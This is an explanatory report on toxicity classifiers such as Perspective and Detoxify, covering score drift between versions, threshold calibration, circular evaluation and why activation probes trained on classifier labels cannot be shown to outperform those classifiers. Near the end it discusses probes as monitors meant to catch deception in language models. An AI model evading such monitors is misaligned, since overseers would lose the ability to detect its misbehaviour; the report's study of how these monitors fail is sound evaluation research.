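On ordinary English comments from Perspective's traffic, the old model had an AUC of 0.974 and the new one 0.977. Two models with such similar AUCs can still label thousands of texts differently at a threshold of 0.5. One version may give lower scores overall, or the two may make their mistakes on different texts.

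The new model also made some of the old mistakes in new languages. Lees and colleagues tested it on template sentences that native speakers had written in 12 languages. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", its BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, about as bad as TOXICITY@1's 0.43 for the English word. (These results appear to be for a smaller version of the model than the one Jigsaw launched.)

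### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

*RealToxicityPrompts* has about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range. It splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompt to a language model and measure how toxic the model's own continuation is. The downloadable dataset includes Perspective's scores from 2020.

Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023:

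| | Scored before September 2020 | Scored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences in the top quarter of the range | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The published paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but its table shows a 46% fall. Rounding 11,676 down to 11,000 would give 49%, which may explain the error.

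The ten prompts whose scores fell furthest all look harmless. One, about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Another, which begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals", fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Among the prompts that became toxic, the ten with the largest increases mostly contained swear words in unusual forms or inside longer words. For example, a prompt about "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. A character-level model should be better at recognising such words, so English may have moved to the new model by then. But retraining an older type of model on more data could have had a similar effect.

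The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that the newer version no longer labeled toxic. This suggests that it produced fewer false positives on identity terms, but the evidence is weak because word counts don't show whether the prompts were harmless. The researchers also didn't compare either version's scores with human labels, so their results can't establish which version was more accurate overall.

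The 46% also doesn't apply to other text. *RealToxicityPrompts* deliberately included far more high-scoring sentences than ordinary web pages contain, and a sample chosen that way collects the scoring model's false positives. Almost any other model would give those sentences lower scores on average, even if it were no more accurate.

### Drift in comparisons between language models

Drift is most harmful when a researcher compares scores from different dates. For example, Stanford researchers keep adding language models to the HELM benchmark. They scored each model's continuations when they added it and left the scores unchanged afterward, so two models in the same ranking could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

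In April 2023, only about six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. On toxic prompts, this share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because other models moved ahead of it.

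The labels of the prompts matter as well as those of the continuations, because HELM reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. For text-curie-001, the same stored text gives three different results:

| Prompt scores | Continuation scores | Toxic share after toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10.7% |
| Old | April 2023 | 9.0% |
| April 2023 | April 2023 | 12.8% |

The middle row mixes two versions, which Pozzobon and colleagues describe as standard practice because most researchers reuse the published prompt scores. The model looks least toxic in this row. The newer version labels far fewer prompts toxic, and those that remain are probably more offensive and so draw more toxic continuations. Every other model in the benchmark also had a higher toxic share when the researchers rescored the prompts as well as the continuations.

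Comparing scores from different versions of Perspective can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making a language model's output less toxic, had a published *expected maximum toxicity* of 33.2%. This metric is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference.

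The published comparison of UDDIA with older techniques used results for those techniques copied from a 2021 paper. Later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the comparison probably favoured UDDIA, the newer method. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with one version, UDDIA's own score fell by almost a third, but it looked more toxic relative to the other techniques than in the published comparison.

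### What happens to a classifier trained on the old labels

Suppose a classifier learns to reproduce every prompt's 2020 label perfectly. How well would it do on a test that used Perspective's 2023 scores as the correct answers?

The published numbers are enough to work this out. Of the 11,676 prompts that were toxic in 2023, 232 had been non-toxic in 2020, so 11,444 were toxic both times. Subtraction gives the other cells:

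| | Toxic in 2023 | Non-toxic in 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in 2020 | 11,444 | 10,300 | 21,744 |
| Non-toxic in 2020 | 232 | 77,040 | 77,272 |
| Total | 11,676 | 87,340 | 99,016 |

The paper gives 87,475 non-toxic prompts for 2023, 135 more than this table. Perhaps Perspective failed to score some prompts the first time. The difference is too small to change any percentage below by more than one point.

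- **Accuracy:** (11,444 + 77,040) ÷ 99,016 ≈ 89%
- **Recall:** 11,444 ÷ 11,676 ≈ 98%
- **Precision:** 11,444 ÷ 21,744 ≈ 53%

Almost half of the prompts the classifier marks as toxic count as errors, even though it learned its labels without mistakes. Its accuracy is 89%, but a program that called every prompt non-toxic would reach 88%, because only 12% of the prompts counted as toxic in 2023.

A larger network or more prompts with 2020 labels would not improve a precision of 53%, because fitting those labels better only brings the classifier closer to these same numbers.

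The result also depends on which version supplies the training labels. If the classifier learned the 2023 labels perfectly and was tested on the 2020 ones, its precision would be 98% and its recall 53%. It would seem to miss about half of the toxic text, whereas with the versions swapped it would seem to flag far too much text.

Raising the threshold above 0.5 cannot turn the 2020 scores into exactly the 2023 labels, because the order of the prompts by score changed between versions. The 2023 version marked the "assloads" prompt as toxic and the one about the football club as non-toxic, although their 2020 scores were 0.14 and 0.87. A higher threshold might still recover a good part of the lost precision, since only 232 prompts moved from below 0.5 to above it. Researchers can check how much with the new scores that Pozzobon and colleagues released.

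A classifier trained on the old labels can also keep errors that Perspective no longer makes. If the newer version handles "black" and "white" better, a probe trained today on the 2020 labels would learn from identity-term false positives that Jigsaw has already removed.

### Detoxify's replaced weights

Detoxify changed too, but its users can find out when. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which Unitary publishes as files called checkpoints. Unitary's update log records two replacements among the three main models:

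| Model | Date of new weights | Old competition score | New competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased | 3 September 2021 | 93.64 | 93.74 |
| multilingual | 22 October 2021 | 89.71 | 92.11 |

The weights a program gets depend on its version of the Detoxify library. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of detoxify*, a copy of the project's release notes, links the new "unbiased" model to version 0.3.0 and the new multilingual model to the next version, apparently 0.4.0. If a paper gives its library version, readers can usually tell which weights it used. The October 2021 update also renamed one of the "original" model's outputs from "identity_hate" to "identity_attack", which could break an old program but doesn't affect the scores.

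Later updates, including one in October 2026, adapted the library to newer software, and the log mentions no further replacement of these weights.

Many of the labels from Detoxify's "unbiased" model may have changed even though its score rose only slightly. A researcher can check by running both checkpoints on the same texts and counting the labels that differ. The earlier weights should still be available, because the release notes list each new set as a separate release. Perspective's users could compare versions only if someone had saved the old scores.

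### What the archive preserves

After the closure, nobody will be able to run *RealToxicityPrompts* in its original form on a new language model, because Perspective won't be available to score the model's continuations. Researchers also won't be able to repair a ranking like HELM's by rescoring all the old outputs with one version of Perspective, as Pozzobon and colleagues did. Someone who has trained a probe on Perspective's labels won't be able to measure the probe's agreement with Perspective on text that lacks a saved score, or swap an identity term in a sentence and see how Perspective's score changes.

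The archive from Hartmann and colleagues covers some of these needs. They tried to score 6,162,826 records and succeeded with 5,897,618, or 95.7%. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record has scores for toxicity and five other attributes. The collection includes several datasets that are useful for studying drift and bias:

| Dataset | Records | Possible use |
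|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1,968,756 | Comparing the scores with human labels |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | 198,231 | Comparing scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 |
| Wikipedia comments | 159,117 | Comparing the scores with human labels on older comments |
| Dixon and colleagues' template sentences | 89,483 | Measuring false positives for each identity term |

A researcher could use the template sentences, for example, to calculate how often Perspective still marked harmless sentences containing "gay" as toxic in its last year. Researchers won't be able to test new templates.

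The archive doesn't contain the texts, so users have to get each dataset from its original source and match the records by their identifiers. Some social media posts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They couldn't record the model version, so they saved the time of each request instead. If Jigsaw changed the model during those three months, the archive mixes scores from two versions, and users can't tell from the times alone which version produced each score.

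A researcher could train a new classifier to imitate Perspective from the archived scores, but it would have errors of its own. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language. With those files, researchers could score new text with a known version of Perspective, which was never possible while the service was running.

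## How classifier scores become the labels of a probe

Turning classifier scores into training labels for a probe takes only a few lines of code, but almost every step loses information about the text. Suppose a woman writes "You absolute idiot, thank you" to a friend who drove all night to help her move, and Perspective scores the comment 0.62 (an invented number).

### From a comment to a 1

The researcher's program sends Perspective only the text of the comment, which doesn't mention the friendship or the long drive that make the insult affectionate.

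A classifier can also score only part of a long text. Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise*, tested Perspective on song lyrics from a cybercrime forum. They found that it accepted requests of up to 20 kB, or about 20,000 characters, but processed only the first 501 characters. They reported this to Google as a bug, because a user could hide abuse by putting enough harmless text before it. The average lyrics post had about 184 words, so Perspective would have processed roughly half of it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation doesn't mention the limit.

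Truncation creates a mismatch between a probe's labels and the activations it is trained on. If the abuse in a long post starts at character 600, Perspective may label the post non-toxic, but the language model still processes the abuse, and its activations reflect it. The probe then learns to classify such activations as non-toxic. Short texts avoid this problem, and many toxicity experiments limit the language model's output to 20 tokens, about 80 characters of English.

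Next, the program compares 0.62 with the threshold of 0.5 and stores a 1. The thank-you note has the same label as a death threat that scored 0.99, and the opposite label from a comment that scored 0.49. Jigsaw offers the score as an aid to moderators, commenters and readers, who can look at the comment and disagree with the score, but the training program receives only the 1.

Discarding a score's distance from the threshold changes how far a text shifts the probe's weights, because the shift depends on the label minus the probe's current score. Suppose Perspective and the probe both give a comment 0.62. If the researcher used 0.62 as the label, the difference would be zero and the comment would not change the weights. With a label of 1, the difference is 0.38, so training pushes the probe's score above Perspective's.

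The program then runs the comment through the language model, averages the activations over all tokens, and stores the average with the label 1. Nothing in this pair shows that "idiot" caused the high score. The thanks are part of the same average, so they also count as evidence of toxicity.

Before training, the researcher sets aside some of the labelled texts as a test set. If the test set includes another affectionate insult, that text probably also has the label 1, so a probe's correct classification of it as non-toxic counts as an error.

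### What a threshold of 0.5 does when toxicity is rare

Because Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, a score of 0.5 means even odds only in a similar mix. If *s* is the score and π is the share of toxic texts in the researcher's own data, the corrected probability *P* follows from

*P* / (1 − *P*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × π / (1 − π)

This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set. If 5% of the researcher's texts are toxic, the last factor is 1/19:

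| Perspective score | Probability of toxicity if half the texts are toxic | Probability if 5% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 50% |

A text exactly at the threshold is therefore no more likely to be toxic than a randomly chosen text. A researcher who wants the label 1 to mean "more likely toxic than not" would need a threshold of 0.95.

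Many texts score far above 0.5, so the labels as a whole are more accurate than the labels of texts that score just above it. *Lost in Moderation* reports that Perspective flagged 3.3% of harmless texts and missed 20.9% of hateful ones on Civil Comments. At those error rates, 10,000 texts of which 5,000 are toxic would produce about 4,120 toxic labels, and 4% of them would be wrong. If only 500 of the 10,000 were toxic, there would be about 709 toxic labels, and 44% of them would be wrong, because the same error rates would apply to many more harmless texts and far fewer toxic ones.

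In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They divided the score range into 20 equal bands, took 50 tweets from each, and had five trained annotators judge each of the 1,000 tweets. For a tweet that scored about 0.7, the probability that a majority of annotators found it toxic was only about 0.2.

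Half of these tweets scored above 0.5, so that threshold would label 500 of them toxic. But individual annotators marked only between 12 and 103 as toxic. Even by the judgment of the annotator who marked 103, at least 397 of the 500 toxic labels, or 79%, would be wrong.

Some of this gap probably comes from different definitions of toxicity. Vidgen's annotators used Jigsaw's public definition, which is stricter than the instructions for Perspective's raters, so they could label a merely rude tweet non-toxic when Perspective's raters would have labeled it toxic.

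Vidgen and colleagues also fitted a curve that converts Perspective's scores for these tweets into probabilities. On tweets not used for the fitting, the curve lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic). Predicting 0.5 for every tweet would also give 0.25, so on this sample the raw scores were no better as probabilities than a constant guess. They still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. The curve never reverses the order of two tweets, so it changes which threshold is sensible but can't correct the ranking when a harmless tweet scores higher than an abusive one.

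According to Vidgen and colleagues, Perspective recommended a threshold of 0.8. They understood the normalisation to be mainly a way of keeping that threshold useful for moderation when Jigsaw replaced the model. Researchers who label at 0.5 get many more positives. Of the 3,700 tweets received by Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the study, two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so lowering the threshold by only 0.1 multiplied the number of tweets labelled toxic by five.

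### A probe that Detoxify labelled and tested

In an October 2025 experiment, Wehner and Fritz tested whether probes could help train a language model to be less toxic. They used a labelling classifier at every stage. They chose the version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever produced toxic responses.

The model was asked to respond to comments that the human raters of Civil Comments had found toxic. It wrote up to 64 tokens for each, always choosing the most probable next token. Detoxify's RoBERTa classifier, probably the "unbiased" one, then scored each response, and those that scored 0.5 or more were labeled toxic.

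Wehner and Fritz averaged the activations over the response tokens, excluding the prompt. They rescaled each activation to the same mean and spread, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained each probe on 500 responses. On 100 other prompts, Detoxify labelled 22% or 23% of the untrained model's responses toxic, so a typical probe probably had a little over 100 positive examples.

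The researchers also used the same classifier's labels to choose which layer the probes would read. They trained a probe on every layer and kept layer 20, where the AUC on validation data was highest. They then set each probe's cut-off, the score above which a response counts as toxic, to match the most labels on 50 further responses. Only about 11 of those 50 would be toxic, and each response changes the accuracy by two percentage points, so chance has a large influence on the cut-off.

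People judged the comments used as prompts, but the paper reports no human judgments of the responses. Whether a response is toxic can depend on the comment it answers. If the model answers a hateful comment with "I agree with every word", Detoxify scores only that reply and would probably label it non-toxic. The model's activations can still contain information about the hateful comment, because it was in the context when the model wrote the reply. Training on that label teaches the probe to ignore whether the model agreed with a hateful comment or a harmless one.

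Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 responses and compared their weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was only 0.25, and they argue that probes this different are less likely to share failures. This is plausible for errors due to the particular 500 responses but doubtful for Detoxify's systematic errors, because all ten probes learned from its labels. If Detoxify marks friendly swearing as toxic, each set of 500 is likely to contain examples of that error.

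Detoxify returned once more for the final measurement. The researchers had the model write five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and either Detoxify or the probes picked the least and most toxic of the five. They trained the model to prefer the former, then used Detoxify to count toxic responses to 100 new prompts:

| Who picked the responses for training | Toxic responses out of 100, by Detoxify's labels |
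|---|---|
| No training | 23 |
| Detoxify | 11 |
| One probe | 14 |
| Ten probes | 15 |

The first method had an advantage because the same classifier chose its training examples and scored the result. A difference of three or four responses in a single run could also be chance. The fall from 23 is more convincing, but it is a fall in responses that Detoxify labels toxic, and part of it could come from the model swearing less, regardless of what it says about people.

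### Prompts chosen by score and labels for single words

A classifier can also affect a probe's training data before anyone labels a response. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, collected toxic text by giving language models 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that had Perspective scores above 0.5. (When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the dataset in 2023, nearly half of its toxic prompts fell below that threshold.)

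A harmless prompt with a wrongly high score does little damage here, since the model will usually continue it harmlessly and the later steps discard harmless continuations. A wrongly low score is harder to repair, because a prompt that contains veiled abuse but scores 0.2 never enters the collection, so the model never generates continuations from it.

Singh and colleagues then labelled individual tokens. They first scored each complete continuation with a toxicity classifier that Logacheva and colleagues had published in 2022. Then they removed or masked one token at a time and scored the rest again. A token *t* in a continuation *y* counted as toxic if

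*s*(*y*) − *s*(*y* without *t*) ≥ 0.5

where *s* is the classifier's score. A continuation of 20 tokens needs 21 scores, so 2,000 of them need up to 42,000, far more than most researchers could pay people to provide.

Detoxify's scores can illustrate the procedure, although Singh and colleagues used a different classifier for this step. Removing "stupid" from "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" lowers the score by more than 0.99, so "stupid" is labeled a toxic token. An ordinary probe would apply the toxic label to the average activation of the whole sentence, including "tired" and "essay". Masking assigns the entire error to one word, and would do the same to an identity term that raised a harmless sentence's score by 0.5 or more.

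Under this rule, a continuation that scores below 0.5 can't contain a toxic token, because masking can't lower its score below zero. Veiled abuse with a low score therefore again gets no toxic label. Masking can also miss open abuse. Suppose a continuation has two insults and scores 0.99, and masking either one lowers the score only to 0.97. Neither insult gets the label, because each drop is only 0.02, although the single insult in a milder continuation would get it.

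Singh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for tying toxicity to individual words when it often depends on the whole text. Their own scores come from whole continuations, but the rule still selects cases where one token accounts for most of the score. They found that varying the required drop between 0.3 and 0.8 hardly affected their final results. That would make sense if most of the selected tokens were swear words and insults whose removal eliminates nearly the entire score.

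Their main method uses the tokens to find directions in the final layer's activations that make toxic words more probable, and weakens those directions while the model writes. One version adds a probe, a logistic regression that predicts whether the next token is likely to be toxic, and intervenes only when the probe predicts that it is. The average Detoxify score of Mistral-7B's continuations was 50.4% without intervention, 31.4% with constant intervention and 28.6% with the probe. The paper doesn't state where the probe's training labels came from. The masked tokens are an obvious candidate for the toxic examples, but readers can't tell how the researchers chose the non-toxic ones.

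### Human labels in training, a classifier in the test

Other researchers train their probes on the human labels from Jigsaw's first Kaggle competition. An influential early example is Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Their probe read the averaged final-layer activations of GPT-2 medium and matched 94% of the human labels on validation comments. (About 90% of the comments in this dataset are non-toxic, so always answering "non-toxic" would match about 90%.)

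*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) trained the same kind of probe for four language models, with test accuracies above 91%. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) trained separate probes for insults, threats, obscenity, identity hate and other toxicity. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) treated each neuron as a classifier instead of training a probe, and ranked the neurons by how well they separated 500 toxic comments from 2,000 non-toxic ones.

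All four aimed to explain or reduce the toxic text that language models write, so they also had to measure it. For that, all four used a classifier:

| Work | Language models | Source of training labels | Classifier that scored the models' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz | Gemma-3-1B | Detoxify, on whole responses | Detoxify |
| Singh and colleagues | Mistral-7B and three others | Logacheva and colleagues' classifier, on masked tokens; not stated for the probe | Detoxify |
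| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Human raters | Perspective |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Human raters | Perspective |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and three others | Human raters | Detoxify |
| Suau and colleagues | Eight models, 1.5 to 40 billion parameters | Human raters | A RoBERTa classifier in place of Perspective |

Jigsaw paid years earlier for the human labels, which cover comments that people wrote on Wikipedia. A probe trained on them learns from the model's activations as it reads someone else's comment, but researchers then apply the probe while the model writes. Wehner and Fritz's probes learned from the model's own writing, which is closer to how they would be used, but nobody had labelled that text by hand. To get human labels for it, researchers in these experiments would have had to pay for new judgments.

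Probes trained on human labels may also react to identity terms. Cho and colleagues found the tokens most similar to each probe's weights. For the identity-hate probe, the top four were "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are names of groups rather than slurs. The probe's task was to distinguish identity hate from other kinds of toxicity, and a group's name is a good clue for that, so this result doesn't prove that the probe would flag a harmless sentence.

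The researchers also used the probe to change the model's output. They subtracted its weights from the model's activations whenever those weights matched the activations better than the other probes' weights did, which makes the model less likely to produce those tokens. Perspective then scored the output, and the average fell from 0.415 to 0.089. If Perspective still gave harmless sentences higher scores for mentioning gay people, the average could have fallen partly because the model stopped mentioning them. The insult and obscenity probes mostly matched swear words, so less swearing probably explains more of the drop.

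A different weakness of Yang and colleagues' test is that the probes and Detoxify, which graded the results, may have learned from the same Jigsaw competition data. They describe their version of Detoxify as a BERT model, which fits the "original" version trained on that data. Any pattern in the competition's ratings could then influence both the probes and the grades.

Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective because it wasn't public and might be discontinued, which is now happening. Their substitute had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 with Perspective, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each classifier called 22% of texts toxic, the share among the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts in 2020, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that they disagreed on about 12% of all texts, and that each called about a quarter of the other's toxic texts non-toxic.

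## Why the probe cannot outscore the classifier that labelled its test data

If Perspective labels both the training and test sets, a probe can at best match Perspective's score. If people label the test set instead, a probe trained on Perspective's labels can beat Perspective, but by no more than the share of texts on which the probe and Perspective disagree.

### Testing a probe on the classifier's own labels

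When Perspective's labels serve as a test's correct answers, Perspective's accuracy is 100%. Its AUC is 1, because every text labelled toxic scores higher than every text labelled non-toxic. A probe can match this accuracy only by repeating all of Perspective's mistakes.

Suppose a test set has ten sentences, five of which people find toxic. Perspective labels eight correctly. It marks "I am a woman who is deaf" as toxic and "Madarchod, let it go!" as non-toxic, as earlier versions of the service did. Four probes could then get these results:

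| Probe | Correct by Perspective's labels | Correct by people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Corrects only the sentence about deafness | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Corrects both mistakes | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Copies both mistakes and adds two new ones | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The probe loses a point each time it correctly classifies a sentence that Perspective mislabelled. On Perspective's labels, the probe that makes no mistakes gets the same score as the one that makes four. AUC has the same problem. If a probe scores all five toxic sentences above all five harmless ones, and orders the sentences within each group at random, its AUC on Perspective's labels averages only 0.80.

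Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, shows the equivalent result for search engines. A search test compares an engine's results with a list of relevant documents. An engine loses points for finding a relevant document that is missing from the list, so it cannot outscore whatever produced the list. Soboroff extends the argument to any test with a fixed answer key, so a model also cannot outscore the people who labelled its test set. The limit set by human labels is much less of a problem for toxicity, because Jigsaw defines toxicity by how people react to a comment.

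Soboroff makes an exception for a labelling model that has more relevant information than the systems being tested. Perspective was trained on far more human judgments than the few hundred or few thousand labels used to train a typical probe, so researchers can use its labels to show that a probe is much worse than Perspective, but not that it is better.

### What the labels can show about activations

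Perspective's label depends only on the text it receives. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a language model's activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence they come from:

I(label; activations) ≤ I(label; text)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing the text removes all uncertainty about Perspective's label, because running the same version of Perspective on that text reproduces the label.

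A probe can still measure how easily the label can be extracted from the activations. If a logistic regression matches most of Perspective's labels, then a weighted sum of activations is enough to predict most of them, but this doesn't show that the model represents harm or the author's intent.

If Perspective labels the affectionate "You absolute idiot, thank you" as toxic, a probe that agrees may be responding only to "idiot". The model may also represent the gratitude, but the test can't show whether it does, because a probe doesn't score higher for using that information.

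A simple classifier that sees only the text may match the same labels nearly as well as a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, while classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers then used GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". On one dataset, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned the phrasing of the malicious prompts in its training data more than what they asked for.

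Probes can outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Probes on four language models had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On prompts from another source, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The labels for those prompts came from the benchmark's own moderation, so, as Tsatsos acknowledges, the results show how well the probes match that moderation.

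The strength of the text-only classifier also matters. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared probes on 15 language models with classifiers that used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarise a sentence. Both learned from the same examples. When the probes read the activations at the end of the user's request, they did about as well as the embedding classifiers but no better. Mishra and colleagues treat a tie like this as a sign that the probe has learned a judgment the wording alone supports. A probe would have to beat the text-only classifiers to suggest that its judgment goes beyond the text.

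None of these three studies took its labels from Perspective or Detoxify. With such labels, even a probe that clearly outperformed word counts wouldn't be evidence of a judgment beyond the text. Perspective is a neural network that takes account of word order and disguised spelling, so a probe could outperform word counts by reproducing more of what Perspective does. Testing whether the activations contain more than that requires human labels for texts that Perspective gets wrong, such as veiled abuse or friendly insults.

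This limits what the experiment by Wehner and Fritz can show. They chose toxicity as a convenient test case for a method they hope will work against deception, which is hard to detect from a model's output. In one condition, probes that weren't used to train the model reached an AUC of 0.994. But Detoxify supplied the labels, so the AUC measures how well the probes predict Detoxify's labels for the responses from the model's activations. A probe for deception would have to detect what a text classifier misses, and an experiment scored against Detoxify's labels can't test whether a probe does that.

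### Accuracy against human judgment

When people label the test set, the probe and its labelling classifier can both make mistakes, and either can score higher. Let *d* be the share of texts on which they disagree, and *q* the share of those disagreements where the probe is right.

Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those texts add equally to their accuracies. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible labels. The disagreements therefore add *dq* to the probe's accuracy and *d*(1 − *q*) to the classifier's. Subtracting one from the other gives

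acc(probe) − acc(classifier) = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*)

acc(probe) = acc(classifier) + *d*(2*q* − 1)

The probe is more accurate if it wins more than half of the disagreements, and the difference can never exceed *d*.

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and a probe agrees with it on 95% of texts. Then *d* is 0.05, and the probe's accuracy must lie between 75% and 85%. In a test of 1,000 texts, the classifier makes 200 mistakes and the two disagree on 50 texts:

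| *q* | Classifier's mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Mistakes in common | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 175 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 160 | 83% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 85% |

Even in the best case, the probe repeats 150 of the classifier's 200 mistakes. If it disagreed with the classifier more often, it could gain more, but never more than 20 points, because the classifier has only 200 mistakes to correct.

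The formula also shows why agreement is a poor way to choose between probes. If a second probe agrees with the same classifier on 99% of texts, its accuracy must be between 79% and 81%. A researcher who selects for agreement will choose it over the first probe, even if the first is 85% accurate. Wehner and Fritz used AUC on Detoxify's labels to choose which layer to read, which favours the layer that best reproduces those labels.

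The same calculation works for any subset of the test data if accuracy and agreement are both measured on that subset. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. If a probe agreed with Perspective on 95% of those posts, its false positive rate would be between 37.3% and 47.3%. Agreement over the whole test set is not enough to calculate this range. If 50 of 1,000 texts are harmless sentences that name a group, a probe with 95% overall agreement could disagree with Perspective on all 50 of them or on none.

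*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides experimental evidence that a model can beat the source of its labels. The study trained large language models (students) on labels from smaller ones and tested them against the correct answers. On 22 language tasks, the largest student trained on the smallest model's labels typically closed about 25% of the accuracy gap between that small model and a student trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

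The students also copied the labelling model's mistakes. In many cases, students trained without the added term agreed with the labelling model more often than it was right, so they must have shared some of its wrong answers. In the example above, a student that agrees 95% of the time with a classifier that is 80% accurate must share its mistakes on at least 15% of all texts.

These students differ from an ordinary probe because training changed the whole language model. The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes on unchanged activations. On average, probes trained on the smaller models' labels did worse than probes trained on correct labels.

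Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that a gain is certain under some conditions:

loss(student) ≤ loss(labeller) − misfit

The loss is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. The misfit measures how far the student's probabilities are from the labeller's. A student that still differs from the labeller after training therefore has a lower loss than the labeller, by at least the misfit.

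The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary probe, because it requires that the average of any two classifiers the student could learn is also one it could learn. This isn't true of logistic regressions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by combining many regressions, which they train with a different penalty from the usual one. They also assume that some available classifier would give the correct probabilities from the activations, but researchers studying toxicity are often trying to find out whether one does.

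Whether an ordinary probe is right in more than half of its disagreements with the classifier depends on the kind of mistakes in its labels. To estimate *q*, people need to judge only the texts on which the two disagree.

### Circular evaluation

Testing a probe against the output of the classifier that labelled its data is an example of what Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. They describe a three-step loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, tested the resulting models against Perspective's output or benchmarks it had labelled, and then also used Perspective to grade those models. At each step, researchers used a threshold such as 0.7 to convert scores into labels treated as correct, and papers often didn't report which threshold they used. A model that had learned Perspective's identity-term false positives did well in such tests because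 the test labels contained the same false positives.

Filtering can hide errors in a similar way. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text before training a language model. If the filter also removes harmless posts in African-American English, the model learns less about the dialect. A later test that scores the model's output with Perspective won't detect this loss, and may even give better scores to a model that avoids the dialect.

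Hartmann and colleagues base this account on published papers and didn't measure how much the loop inflates results. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured this for search engines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They took the results that research teams had submitted to a 2024 search evaluation and reordered them with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Human judges confirmed that the reordered results were better.

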